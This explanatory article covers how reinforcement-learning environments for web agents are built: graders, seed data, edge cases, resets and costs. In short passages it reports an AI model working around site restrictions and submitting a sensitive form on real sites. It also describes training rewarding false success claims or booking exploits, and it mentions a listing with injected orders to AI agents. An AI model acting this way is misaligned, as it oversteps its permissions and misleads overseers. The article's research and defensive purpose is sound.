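# Hand-built reinforcement-learning environments for web agents: how they are made and what they teach

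## What a training environment for web agents is

A web agent is an AI system that operates websites on a person's behalf. It reads pages, clicks, types and scrolls to complete tasks such as booking a flight, filing an expense report or finding a figure. It is built around a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model learns a good deal about websites from this text but gets no practice in using them. Developers provide that practice through reinforcement learning, in which a program attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Much of this practice takes place in training environments, which are working imitations of shops, mail programs, booking sites and office software that the developer controls completely and no real customer uses.

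### Environment, task, grader, rollout

An environment is the simulated application an agent acts in, together with its data and its rules for what each action changes. *Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research paper by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues on training agents in twelve such environments, formally defines an environment by five parts: the possible states of the application, the actions a browser allows, the rule for how an action changes the state, the rule for what the agent sees of a state, and the starting database. The records in that starting database are the seed data. "State" here means the contents of the database, not the picture on the screen. A developer who owns the database can therefore reset it, restoring it to exactly its starting point before the next attempt, and can also look up what an agent actually did.

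A task is an instruction to the agent plus the check that scores the attempt. The grader is the program or model that carries out the check, and the reward is the number it returns, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first page to the last action. A single simulated application can support hundreds of tasks, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI.

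The terminology is not yet standard. Barber and Denain note that in older reinforcement-learning usage, the environment includes the scoring rule, and a task is just a particular starting state. Today, some developers use "environment" to mean one software container with a single task in it, while others use it to mean a collection of many. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, calls an attempt a "trial" and the record of it a "transcript". Many researchers call the grader a "verifier", and Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* calls simulated sites "gyms".

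### One attempt at one task

A training environment might be an invented lodging site with a search form, a results page with filters, a page for each flat, a checkout and a list of the user's bookings. Its seed data contain a few hundred flats with prices and calendars, and one guest account, already logged in, with a saved card and no bookings. The task is "book the cheapest two-bedroom flat in Lisbon for four guests, 12 to 15 March, with free cancellation".

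The rollout begins with a prompt, which gives the model the instruction and a list of the actions it may take. The model also receives its first observation, a view of the site's opening page. It writes a short piece of reasoning and then one action, such as a click on the destination box. The browser carries out the click, the site changes, and the model receives a new observation. This cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches the step limit.

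On the invented site, the agent types "Lisbon", opens the calendar, picks 12 and 15 March, raises the guest count from one to four and presses the search button. Each of these steps takes at least one action. On the results page, it ticks the filter for two bedrooms and sorts by price. The flat at the top costs €82 a night. The agent opens its page, scrolls down and finds near the bottom that the booking is non-refundable. It goes back and opens the next flat, which costs €88 a night and has free cancellation. It reserves that one, confirms at the checkout and declares the task complete.

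The grader runs only then. It compares the database with the starting copy and looks for a new booking of the right flat, for the right nights, for four guests. That booking exists, so the reward is 1. If the agent had booked the €82 flat, the site would have displayed the same confirmation page, but the reward would have been 0.

Researchers describe this cycle as a partially observable Markov decision process. *REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, presents 11 replica sites, including an Airbnb-like one named "Staynb". In its notation, a site is in some state *s* at step *t*. The agent receives an observation *o* and chooses an action *a* based on the task and possibly on what it has seen so far. The site's code then determines the state at step *t* + 1. The agent receives the reward at the final step. "Partially observable" means that the screen shows only part of the state. The cheapest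 flat was non-refundable all along, but the agent could not know this before it scrolled.

An agent observes a page mainly through its structure or a screenshot. The structure can be the full tree of elements from which the browser draws the page (the document object model, or DOM) or the accessibility tree, a slimmer version made for screen readers. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), a system built at Apple, gives the model only a screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels and the page's address, and the model returns the pixel position of its click. It avoids page structure because this is so inconsistent from site to site that relying on it can hurt an agent's performance on new sites. Anthropic observes that working through the DOM is fast but uses a lot of text, and that a screenshot is more efficient for a shopping page on Amazon, while extracting the text makes more sense for summarising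 a Wikipedia article.

### From scores to a changed model

The model's actions on any page depend on its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. Training changes the weights a little at a time to make actions from high-scoring rollouts more probable. But a reward of 1 after twenty actions doesn't show which actions mattered or whether the task was easy.

Group-relative training handles part of this by comparing attempts. The developer runs the same task several times from the same starting state, and the update favours the rollouts that scored above the group's average. The best-known version is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Suppose the model attempts the Lisbon task eight times, and three attempts end with the right booking while five end with the non-refundable flat or the wrong dates. The update then makes the model more likely to do what it did in those three, including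 scrolling down to the cancellation terms before reserving, without anyone having to write a rule about those terms. But if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from the comparison, as Barber and Denain point out.

Even a small research run can take thousands of rollouts. Pandya and colleagues used 16 tasks for each update and eight rollouts per task, so the model's weights changed once every 128 rollouts. They report results after 50 updates, or 6,400 rollouts, on a pool of 353 different tasks.

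Developers usually begin with imitation before using reinforcement learning. They train the model to reproduce recordings of people, or of a stronger model, completing tasks correctly. Pandya and colleagues argue that imitation is limited because a recording in which everything goes right contains no example of noticing a wrong turn and undoing it. Recordings of failure would not help much either, since a strong model's mistakes differ from a weaker one's. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own mistakes, so it needs an environment in which to make them.

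### Why not practise on the real web

Comparing rollouts within a group makes sense only if they all start from the same state, and a real website can't be reset. On a real lodging site, the first successful attempt would take the flat off the market, so the second would have a different right answer. Sites also change without the agent's interference, as listings expire and companies redesign their checkouts. Amazon AGI Lab warns that an overnight redesign can turn yesterday's correct rollout into a misleading example. *WebHarbor* (2026), which presents a collection of 153 simulated sites, found that website changes had made 22% of the tasks outdated in WebVoyager, a widely used set of test tasks on live sites.

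Many sites also block automated visitors. The WebHarbor team found that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, another live test set. These figures cover only two test sets and come from people offering an alternative, but a measurement by Pandya and colleagues is consistent with them. The same model completed 50.9% of WebVoyager tasks from an ordinary data-centre connection and 66.5% through a commercial browser service that gets around such blocks. Training makes the problem worse because it needs so many visits. Div Garg, whose start-up AGI built the REAL replicas, describes wanting thousands of agents on a site at once. "If you do that on a real website, you will get blocked," he says in *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star.

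Serving sites from their own machines also let Kar and colleagues cut the browser's time per action from about 1.5 seconds to between 50 and 150 milliseconds, and training as a whole ran 30 to 40% faster. *MintAct* (2026), which describes a later agent trained on the same kind of generated sites, cites network delay and bot detection among the reasons for avoiding the live web.

A grader on the live web also can't query a lodging company's database, so it has to infer the outcome from screenshots and the agent's own account. The grader is usually a second language model, called an LLM judge. According to Pandya and colleagues, LLM judges typically err by accepting a confident claim about an action that never took effect. Such errors are tolerable noise in a test averaged over hundreds of tasks. They are much worse in training, because the update strengthens whatever earned the reward, so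 the model learns to make the false claims that pass.

Mistakes on real sites also affect real people. Amazon AGI Lab describes an untrained agent as clicking at random, deleting data or buying $5,000 items. Finished models make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and in other cases worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. Some incidents involved sites run by US government agencies. The incidents arose in evaluations and everyday internal use, not in training, and Anthropic rates their real-world impact as minimal. It nonetheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). A half-trained model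 that repeats each task many times would have far more opportunities to do damage.

Real sites also limit what an agent can practise in two other ways. Most consequential work, such as banking, mail and health records, requires a login, and nobody can give a learning agent thousands of real accounts. Developers also cannot make a real site produce an edge case, a less common condition that changes the right action. Garg and colleagues mention out-of-stock items and slow connections. On the lodging site, an edge case might be a flat that someone else books between the agent's search and checkout.

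Training on live websites is still possible despite these objections. In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) trained an agent by reinforcement learning on nearly 300,000 tasks on live websites, keeping a running blocklist of sites that refused access and using an LLM judge for the reward. The objections matter most for tasks that change something on the site, since a task like looking up an opening time leaves nothing behind that could affect the next rollout.

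### From toy pages to replica offices

The idea is older than today's language models. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) let agents work with raw keyboard and mouse actions, and already worried about how to define a reward and keep tasks reproducible on a changing web. For real sites, they stored the web traffic and replayed it offline, a technique that Kar and colleagues revived in 2026. The project is better known for MiniWoB, its set of toy web pages. *WebArena* (2023) moved on to complete sites. It uses open-source software that many real sites run on, filled with data from real counterparts, and is self-hosted to avoid changing content and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site, a content management system and a map, with 812 tasks in all. An extension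 in 2024, VisualWebArena, added tasks that depend on images. These sites were first used mainly for testing. Some groups then trained agents on them, but a handful of sites offers little variety. Large-scale training came in 2025 and 2026, when start-ups began copying commercial products for the big AI companies and research groups went from a dozen sites to hundreds or thousands.

AI coding agents, which write and debug software with little supervision, account for much of that growth. Kar and colleagues had one, Claude Code, generate about 2,800 small sites. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) gives a coding agent screenshots of a real site, and the agent writes the replica along with the scripts that start and reset it. In a hand-built environment today, people may write hardly any of the code. They still choose the user flows (the chains of dependent steps,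 such as search, select and pay, that get something done on a site), the edge cases, the seed data, and what counts as success.

*WebHarbor* illustrates this division of labour. Over about five months, 57 volunteers produced its 153 sites and 3,518 tasks. For most of the sites, contributors named the core functions, a language model expanded these into candidate flows, and people reviewed and refined them. Coding agents wrote the pages, the server code and the database. Human reviewers compared each result with the original site, carried out every task from start to finish and sent defects back to the coding agents, usually in two or three rounds of one to two hours each. The reviewers also developed the graders. Pandya and colleagues give AI more of the work: people write the initial scenarios and supervise, while separate AI agents build, check and repair. Without close supervision, the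 results can be poor. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". Vibe coding means accepting AI-written code without examining it.

### Who builds them

Specialist start-ups are the most visible builders. Garg's AGI has cloned Amazon, Airbnb and Gmail under names such as Omnizon and Staynb. Its copy of United Airlines' site kept the airline's name and logo until United's lawyers sent a takedown notice, and is now called "Fly Unified". Matrices also builds replica websites. Plato copies the software and tasks of whole jobs in fields such as accounting, customer support and healthcare administration. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will use its new funding to pay professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations.

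Older data vendors such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now sell environments too. A founder interviewed by Barber and Denain said their advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can put many task writers on a project quickly. AI companies also build their own environments, and one founder has recently seen substantially more of this. Building in-house avoids paying a vendor's margin, in a market where contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and keeps a lab's training priorities secret. Because of that secrecy, the detailed public evidence comes mostly from research groups that publish their environments, and much less from the environments used to train the leading commercial models.

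Software companies are the remaining group. A company like Salesforce or Slack knows its own product's interface and edge cases better than any outsider who copies it. AI labs have formed more partnerships with product companies, but Barber and Denain could not establish how much environment-building these involve. Other companies don't want agents on their sites. Amazon, whose own lab trains agents in simulated sites, has blocked most AI agents from its shop and sued the start-up Perplexity over a tool that shops there for its users.

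## Choosing which sites, user flows and edge cases to simulate

A real lodging site has a search page and a checkout, but also a loyalty scheme, gift cards, a help centre, separate pages for hosts and many ways for a payment to fail. Builders copy only part of this, choosing what an agent will practise on. An environment's coverage is the sites, user flows and edge cases it contains, and how often each comes up.

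Some sites hardly need simulating. Halluminate, a start-up that sells training environments, recommends a simulator when a user flow has no close equivalent elsewhere, when no open-source application behaves the same way, or when the flow includes an action, such as payment, whose outcome is hard to check on the real site. The invented lodging site meets the last condition because it has a checkout.

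### Copying the product or working backwards from the task

Halluminate describes the usual approach as copying a product feature by feature, then writing tasks for the copy. This gives broad coverage, and builders can partly automate it. *WebArena-Infinity* (Zhou, 2026) used AI agents to generate ten sites and 1,260 tasks from documents such as user manuals. But much of the work goes into screens that no task uses.

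A feature list also leaves out how features interfere with one another. In GoodBuy, one of Halluminate's simulated shops, the tab for delivery instructions is below the address form, so saving the address first seems natural. But saving it closes the tab and prevents the agent from entering the instructions, and agents often failed at this step. A manual would probably describe both the form and the tab without mentioning that saving the form closes the tab. Halluminate's engineers spent much of their time comparing the copy with the original, screen by screen, to fix small differences in logic and behaviour.

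The alternative is to list the user flows first and build only what those flows require. Halluminate did this for Westworld, a set of five simulated shopping and travel sites made with the web-agent company Yutori. In its flight-booking flow, the user chooses airports and dates, searches, filters, selects an itinerary and confirms. The flow has no loyalty pages, advertisements, seat maps or offers of extras.

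Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, applied the same principle to the customer-support desk of a fictional seller of computer parts. Their agent uses 23 software tools instead of web pages. The company has more than 2,500 records of 14 kinds, including orders, warranties and promotions, but each kind is included because some task depends on it. The team preferred a world that supports varied, difficult tasks to a bigger one full of redundant tasks.

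Pandya and colleagues call an environment deep if an agent can carry out every chosen flow from start to finish through the interface, and if each flow leaves a trace in the database precise enough to check. By this definition, a copy of a banking site can be deep even if it lacks a feature that no chosen flow uses, but a lodging site where nobody can set the number of guests is shallow, however many pages it has. They also require that early choices constrain later ones and that a message one user sends arrives in another user's inbox. Even a narrow set of flows takes a lot of building. Their lodging site, EchoStay, has about 87 routes (the addresses its server responds to) and 23 database tables.

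Working backwards from a list of flows misses whatever the list leaves out. Finding the cheapest flight doesn't involve seat maps or extras, but on many real airline sites they come between the chosen itinerary and the payment page, and a customer who wants the cheapest fare has to decline them. An agent trained on a flow without these pages gets no practice declining them. On the lodging site, a builder could safely drop the gift cards and the hosts' pages, but should probably keep a pre-ticked box for travel insurance at the checkout.

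### Starting from failures or from real use

Builders can also choose what to simulate by looking at the mistakes models make. Halluminate found that agents remain unreliable at picking dates in a calendar, even after thorough training. Pandya and colleagues point out that adding another booking site wouldn't fix this, because it would add only one of the many calendar designs on the web. They therefore built an environment around the date picker alone. Its 100 front ends present six basic types of picker in ten settings, and its harder tasks ask for dates such as "the last Thursday of January 2026" or ten business days after a given start. A companion environment does the same for nested search filters, with 20 types of control across 200 front ends. The model's improvement carried over to designs it had not trained on.

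Yutori applies the idea to its whole training programme. According to Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026), the company examines a newly trained model's rollouts for recurring failures and writes the next round of tasks to target them. Agents also explore each application beforehand to find out what can be done in it. In two months, this process produced more than 10,000 tasks across hundreds of applications.

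This method can only find failures that existing environments can provoke. If no environment logs the agent out, no rollout will fail for that reason, and expired sessions will never appear on the list. Training the agent on a single control also leaves out dependencies between steps, such as when changing the dates alters which flats are refundable.

Records of real use help with the first of these gaps. Halluminate takes queries that people have given to working agents, such as "find the cheapest nonstop flight", and turns them into templates that it fills with invented routes and prices. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say that selected user data let Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of coding tools, train competitive models without a big lab's resources. They think Google is especially well placed because its product managers can see how hundreds of millions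 of people use Docs, Sheets and Maps, but they expect internal politics to slow any use of this data in training. In *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use*, Yue builds tasks from real user traffic on the live web and objects that cloned sites leave too much out.

Usage records are biased too, because they show what people asked of the product as it was. If an agent is bad at group bookings, its users soon stop requesting them, and a builder reading the logs may conclude that nobody wants them. A software maker can fill some of the gaps, since its support staff know the error states that customers run into, but its inside knowledge covers only its own product, and much office work also involves colleagues. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data vendor Mercor, says that when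 he asks people what share of their work tasks require interacting with others, most answer 60 or 70%. He estimates that about 1% of AI tests measure such interaction. Both figures are off the cuff, but the gap would still be large if they were well off.

Most builders mix these methods, but the resulting selection can still be unbalanced. For their reinforcement-learning run, Pandya and colleagues used five of their ten full sites: a bank, a code-hosting service, a forum, a music service and the lodging site. They describe these as one from each category of work, but by their own grouping, three of the five belong to "community, media and travel" and none to the category that contains mail, calendars and chat.

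### A list of edge cases for the lodging site

A list of user flows describes how a site behaves when everything works. The table below adds what can go wrong with the invented Lisbon booking (four guests, three nights, free cancellation).

| Kind | What happens | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A search for "Lisbon" finds nothing because hosts entered "Lisboa" | Try the other spelling |
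| Data | The list stops after ten flats, all non-refundable | Load the next page |
| Data | Another guest takes the €88 flat during checkout | Go back and book the next cheapest that fits |
| Interface | The calendar is a set of scroll wheels | Set the dates, then read them back |
| Interface | A newsletter pop-up covers the "reserve" button | Close it and carry on |
| Fault | The confirmation page times out after payment | Look in the list of bookings before paying again |
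| Fault | The session expires before payment | Log in again if the user has allowed it, then recheck dates and guests |
| People | The request is only for "somewhere nice in Lisbon in March" | Ask for the dates and the number of guests |
| People | The user writes halfway through that a fifth guest is coming | Search again for five |
| Permission | The checkout demands a passport scan that the user never mentioned | Stop and ask |
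| Hostile content | A listing contains text ordering AI agents to book it | Ignore the order and keep comparing |
| Impossible task | No suitable flat is available for all three nights | Report this and book nothing |

Even strong models can mistake a cut-off list for a complete one. Mehta and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to find all orders for a certain product in November. The search tool returns at most ten results per call, and the model set this limit itself. It got exactly ten orders, the earliest dated 18 November, and reported them as the complete list. The tool's output didn't mark the list as incomplete, but a full page of results that stopped in the middle of the month was a strong hint, and a second query would have shown whether there were more. The researchers saw the same mistake in other leading models. A builder who wants to include this case has to plan the seed data for it,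 because a site with only eight flats in Lisbon never needs a second page to list them.

The same team also left conflicting timestamps and incomplete records in its data, as in real company data. Models that do well on tests with cleaner data then issued wrong refunds, got stuck repeating the same calls or exposed customers' personal details through careless queries.

Several other rows match what human reviewers saw on real websites when they compared Yutori's agent with its competitors. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) describes a half-loaded page whose search bar kept returning "not found" for places that exist. Yutori's agent refreshed and waited until the page recovered, while the other agent gave up without a result. In another case, Yutori's agent reported that no flat with two bedrooms and two bathrooms was available and suggested nearby alternatives, while its competitor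 presented a flat with one bathroom as a match. Yutori chose these examples to advertise its product, but they show why training should include both broken pages and impossible requests. An agent that practises only on broken pages may keep refreshing when there is nothing to find. Practising only on impossible requests may lead it to give up on a page that would load in another five seconds.

Builders most easily forget the rows about people, because a training task normally consists of one clear instruction that never changes. In *RealWebAssist*, Ye, Shi and colleagues found that real instructions can be ambiguous and can shift as users change their minds. Permission deserves its own row because an agent may be able to do things it should not do, as in the incidents on real government websites that Anthropic reported. For hostile content, builders can borrow from security testing. For example,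 *From the Wild Web to the Zoo* presents a simulated web of several connected applications for testing how safely agents behave.

### Combinations and rare events

Edge cases also occur together. If eight conditions from the table can each be present or absent, the same booking task has 2⁸ = 256 versions, too many to write and check for every flow.

Software testers have a standard way around this, which is to cover every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. Eight conditions form 28 pairs, and each pair has four possible states: both present, both absent, or only one or the other present. Six versions are enough to include all 112 of these possibilities:

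| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List cut off at ten | – | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| Flat taken during checkout | – | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| Scroll-wheel calendar | – | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
| Pop-up | – | yes | – | yes | – | yes |
| Timeout after payment | – | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
| Expired session | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Fifth guest | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
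| Hostile listing | – | – | yes | – | yes | yes |

Version 1 is the plain task, so it covers "both absent" for every pair. Each condition is present in three of the other five versions, and no two conditions have the same three. Any two sets of three out of five share at least one version, which covers "both present". Because the sets differ, each also contains a version that the other lacks, which covers the two states where only one condition is present. There are ten ways to pick three versions out of five, so six versions are enough for up to ten conditions.

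The scheme can miss a failure that takes three conditions at once, and some combinations make no sense, such as an empty list that is also cut off. It also comes from testing, where a failure is useful in itself, whereas a model in training learns nothing from a task if it fails all eight attempts. That is a risk with versions 2 to 6, which each put four or five problems into one booking. A sensible builder would therefore add eight versions with one condition each, on which some attempts are likely to succeed. That makes 14 versions, still far fewer than 256.

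Matching how often each condition occurs in real use is a poor way to decide how often to simulate it, because the tasks may then miss rare conditions entirely. Suppose a session expires just before payment in one of every 1,000 real visits. If the 353 tasks that Pandya and colleagues used matched that rate, there would be a 70% chance that none of them included an expired session. A builder would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one.

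It is better to write a fault such as an expired session into the task itself, so that all eight attempts in a group encounter it. Repeating a task that lacks the fault doesn't expose the agent to it. If sessions expired at random during rollouts, the fault would typically affect only one of the eight attempts. That attempt would score below average, and training would discourage whatever the agent happened to do in it.

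Builders therefore have to over-represent rare cases. Putting an expired session into 20 of the 353 tasks makes it about 57 times as common as in real life. But the agent may also learn the false frequency. If one real booking request in 1,000 is impossible, and slow loading makes the results page look empty in 1% of the rest, then out of 100,000 requests, 100 are impossible and 999 only look impossible. An agent that gives up whenever it sees an empty page is right 9% of the time. If the builder makes one training task in ten impossible and leaves slow loading at 1%, then out of 1,000 tasks, 100 are impossible and nine only look impossible. Giving up is now right 92% of the time, so training usually rewards it.

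The remedy is to over-represent the look-alikes as well. In this example, the environment needs about ten slow pages for every truly empty one, however rare both are in real use. Similarly, it should include hostile listings alongside harmless ones that contain instructions, such as how to collect the keys. Over-representing edge cases also makes the pass rate misleading, because an agent that struggles with them will score worse than it would with ordinary customers. Builders who want to know its everyday success rate need a separate set of tasks in which each case appears about as often as it does in real use.

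Balancing the number of tasks per site raises a similar problem. Pandya and colleagues cut their code-hosting tasks from 237 to 120 so that these tasks would not dominate, and repeated some of their 35 banking tasks to reach 60. Repetition gives banking more weight in training but adds no new situations.

### What the budget allows

Kourabi and Patel say a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One person told Barber and Denain that a good replica of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. In *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup*, the pseudonymous andersonbcdefg writes that labs regularly pay hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, for clones of Salesforce and the project tracker Linear. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights make a deal four to five times as expensive.

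Kourabi and Patel describe a copy as a one-time purchase that a lab can reuse for later models. Halluminate's experience suggests that copies need some upkeep. Japan Airlines redesigned its site when Halluminate was halfway through modelling all of it.

Automatic generation is much cheaper. *InfiniteWeb*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, describes a system that produces working websites together with programs for scoring tasks on them, at $1.93 per site according to its project page. *AutoWebWorld* describes 29 generated sites and more than 11,000 verified rollouts collected on them at $0.04 per rollout. One $20,000 copy costs as much as about 10,000 of the $1.93 sites, but its buyer is paying for resemblance to a particular product, down to details like the tab that closes.

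Tasks cost extra. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly gave prices between $200 and $2,000 per task, with $20,000 as a rare extreme. Foody's newer figures range from $50 to $10,000, and he gives $2,000 as an example price for a legal task. Ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour cost Mercor $1,500 before any profit. Some of Mercor's tasks would take a person weeks, so a flat-booking task should be near the bottom of the range.

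Every task also uses computing power. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate $2,400 per task over its lifetime. They assume that each rollout will run to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), that a million tokens cost $15 and that a lab makes 64 attempts at each task:

500,000 × 64 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480

They then assume that a lab uses each task in five training runs, which brings the cost of using it to $2,400. They argue that saving a few hundred dollars on a task's quality is a false economy when the task costs that much to use.

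The three authors run Mechanize, which sells environments, and most of their assumptions are debatable. Rollouts at the time averaged about 100,000 tokens, and the authors projected a fivefold increase within a year. The $15 was what xAI charged customers for Grok 4, and such prices normally exceed what a lab pays for its own computing. The 64 attempts come from the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Yutori and Mehta and colleagues each used 16 attempts per task, which would cut the lifetime figure to $600. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates $10 to $1,000 for a hard software-engineering task, though one reader objects that this is too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

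Foody reports that the computing for an actual training run on 1,800 office tasks cost about $500,000, or $278 per task. That is somewhat below the $480 per task that Erdil and colleagues calculated for one run. They also predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Foody's figure of $2,000 is close to that, although he too is a seller.

Suppose the builder of the lodging site has $200,000, which is too little for a rich copy. A simple one leaves $180,000, enough for 900 tasks at $200 each or 90 tasks at $2,000 each. At $278 of computing per task, one training run would cost another $250,000 for the 900 tasks but only $25,000 for the 90, so the builder may not be able to afford to train on the larger set. With 14 versions of each user flow, 90 tasks cover about six flows. The budget may cover somewhat more, because versions of one flow share seed data and much of their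 grader. Even so, searching, booking, changing dates, cancelling, messaging the host and requesting a refund would leave little money for anything else on the site.

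## Building the simulated site and its data

After the builder of the lodging site chooses its user flows, engineers or coding agents implement them in software. The software must behave identically in every rollout, which few ordinary websites need to do.

### The five parts of an environment

In symbols, the five-part definition by Pandya and colleagues reads

E = (S, A, T, O, D₀)

S is the set of possible database states, and A is the set of browser actions. T is the rule for how an action changes the state, and O is the rule for what the agent sees. D₀ is the starting database. The site's server code implements T. When the agent on the lodging site confirms its booking, T adds a row to the bookings table and marks three nights as taken, and O produces the confirmation page.

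The database works well as the state because a developer can compare it row by row with an earlier version. Screenshots are unreliable for this because the same booking looks different in a narrow browser window or behind a pop-up.

Taken literally, though, the definition omits the state held in the browser, such as typed text, the login cookie and the scroll position. Typing "Lisbon" into the search box normally changes nothing in the database, but it changes what the agent sees and what its next click does. Each rollout therefore needs a fresh browser as well as a restored database to begin from the same starting point.

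### Server rules and interface

Much of T consists of checks. When the agent reserves the €88 flat, the server checks that the flat is free on all three nights and sleeps four. It then calculates the €264 total, charges the saved card, records the booking, blocks the nights and puts a message in the host's inbox. These changes have to succeed or fail together. If the card payment failed but the server still recorded the booking, the agent would see an error message while the grader found a valid booking.

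Under the same rules, early choices limit later ones. The dates and guest count determine which flats the agent can choose from, and the chosen flat determines the cancellation terms. If the agent books the €82 flat and the user then cancels, the user loses €246. A quick copy of the site might refund every cancellation, so the agent's early choices could never cause trouble later.

The server has to enforce these rules itself. If the site prevents double bookings only by greying out dates in the calendar, an agent may discover that it can book a taken flat by typing the dates into the page's address, and training could reward it for doing so.

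Pandya and colleagues argue that the most valuable systems are difficult because of their permissions, shared data and records of past changes, which shallow copies skip. In their health-care environment, an audit trail records every change to an order. They also expect a cancelled meeting to disappear from both participants' calendars.

The interface needs a working control for every action in the chosen flows, but the Echoverse team accepts some loss of surface realism. The version of the interface that the agent receives can still greatly affect its performance. *WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for running simulated sites that gives the agent a trimmed text version of each page. The system removes invisible elements and marks those that respond to a click, based on clues such as whether the mouse pointer would turn into a hand. Removing these marks lowered success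 rates in 17 of 18 comparisons across six models and three sites. GPT-5's rate on a content management system dropped from 57.1% to 37.1%.

Their system also has no scroll action, because it scrolls to the right element automatically. On the lodging site, an agent with this text view could read the cancellation terms as soon as it opened a flat's page, while an agent that works from screenshots would have to scroll down to find them. The database and server rules are the same in both cases, but only the screenshot agent practises looking for information that isn't on the screen.

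### Seed data

Seed data determine which mistakes a task can catch. The Lisbon task has several conditions, so the builder needs flats that fail them one at a time:

| Flat | Price a night | Bedrooms | Sleeps | Free cancellation | Nights already taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €71 | 1 | 4 | yes | none |
| B | €76 | 2 | 3 | yes | none |
| C | €79 | 2 | 4 | yes | 14 March |
| D | €82 | 2 | 4 | no | none |
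| E | €88 | 2 | 4 | yes | none |
| F | €95 | 2 | 5 | yes | none |

Flats A to D are all cheaper than the right answer, E, and each fails exactly one condition. An agent that doesn't raise the guest count will probably book B, and one that ignores the cancellation terms will book D. Without these four, E would be the cheapest flat in Lisbon, and an agent could earn the reward by checking only the price. Flat F becomes the right answer if another guest takes E during checkout, or if a fifth guest joins the trip.

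The other flats make the site plausible, but their records have to be consistent. Each review should come from a guest who stayed in the flat, and every booking in a guest's list should match blocked nights in the flat's calendar.

Builders can take such records from real sources or generate them. Pandya and colleagues use public data where they can find a rich enough set. Their lodging environment, EchoStay, gets real listings, hosts, reviews and amenities from Inside Airbnb, a public dataset compiled from visible short-term-rental listings. Its 5,400 bookings were presumably generated, since the public can't see who booked what. Their forum environment contains 2.55 million comments from a public collection. They had no such source for mail, calendars, banking and health records, so a separate pipeline generates that data under rules that keep it dense and consistent.

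Real data already contain irregularities, such as hosts who write "Lisboa" for "Lisbon". A builder who generates the data has to think of these and add them. But real listings are unlikely to contain flats A to D in exactly the right combination, so a builder who starts from real data may still have to add or edit some records.

### Clock, separate copies and reset

The builder sets the lodging site to a fixed date, such as 2 February, at the start of every rollout. If the site used the real date, the Lisbon task, which requires booking a stay from 12 to 15 March, would become impossible once the stay's start date had passed. An offer of free cancellation until five days before arrival would expire even sooner. The browser needs the same date as the server because the page's own code often determines which month a calendar opens on.

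Stopping the clock causes problems too, because sessions never expire and consecutive messages have the same timestamp. If the clock starts at the fixed date and then runs normally, a session may expire during a slow rollout on a busy machine but not during other attempts at the same task. One way to avoid both problems is to advance the clock by a set amount for each action the agent takes.

Eight attempts at the Lisbon task also need eight copies of the site, so that they don't compete for flat E. Lu and colleagues criticise an earlier training system, WebAgent-R1, for letting several agents share one server, which they say can cause interference and unstable training. Echoverse gives every rollout its own copy of the database. It uses SQLite, which keeps a whole database in a single file, so copying or resetting a database mostly means copying a file.

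Restoring a saved copy of a site's data is more reliable than rerunning the program that generated it. In VeriEnv, the system behind *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, coding agents write a reset script for each site. Some resets did not preserve the random seed, the number that makes a random generator repeat the same sequence, so the new data could differ from the data the tasks depended on. This was the most common cause of wrong verdicts found when people checked the system's graders.

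Restoring a database copy may not undo everything that a rollout changes. Uploaded photos, queued emails and a separate search index can remain after a reset, so an agent's search might return a flat that is no longer in the database. Intended changes also need care, so whenever the Echoverse team edits its seed data, it regenerates and checks the reference database that the tasks' correct answers come from.

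### How Echoverse fits together

Echoverse consists of twelve environments and the pipeline of AI agents that builds them. Ten of the environments are whole applications:

| Application | Database tables | Some of the seed data |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | 13 | 1,100 emails, 374 contacts |
| Calendar | 13 | 196 events |
| Team chat | 15 | 188 channels, 3,200 users |
| Machine-learning platform | 11 | 173 models, 444 datasets |
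| Code hosting | 15 | 81,000 issues, 134,000 merge requests |
| Banking | 10 | 100 accounts, 672 bills |
| Health-care billing | 14 | 250 prior authorisations, 250 denials |
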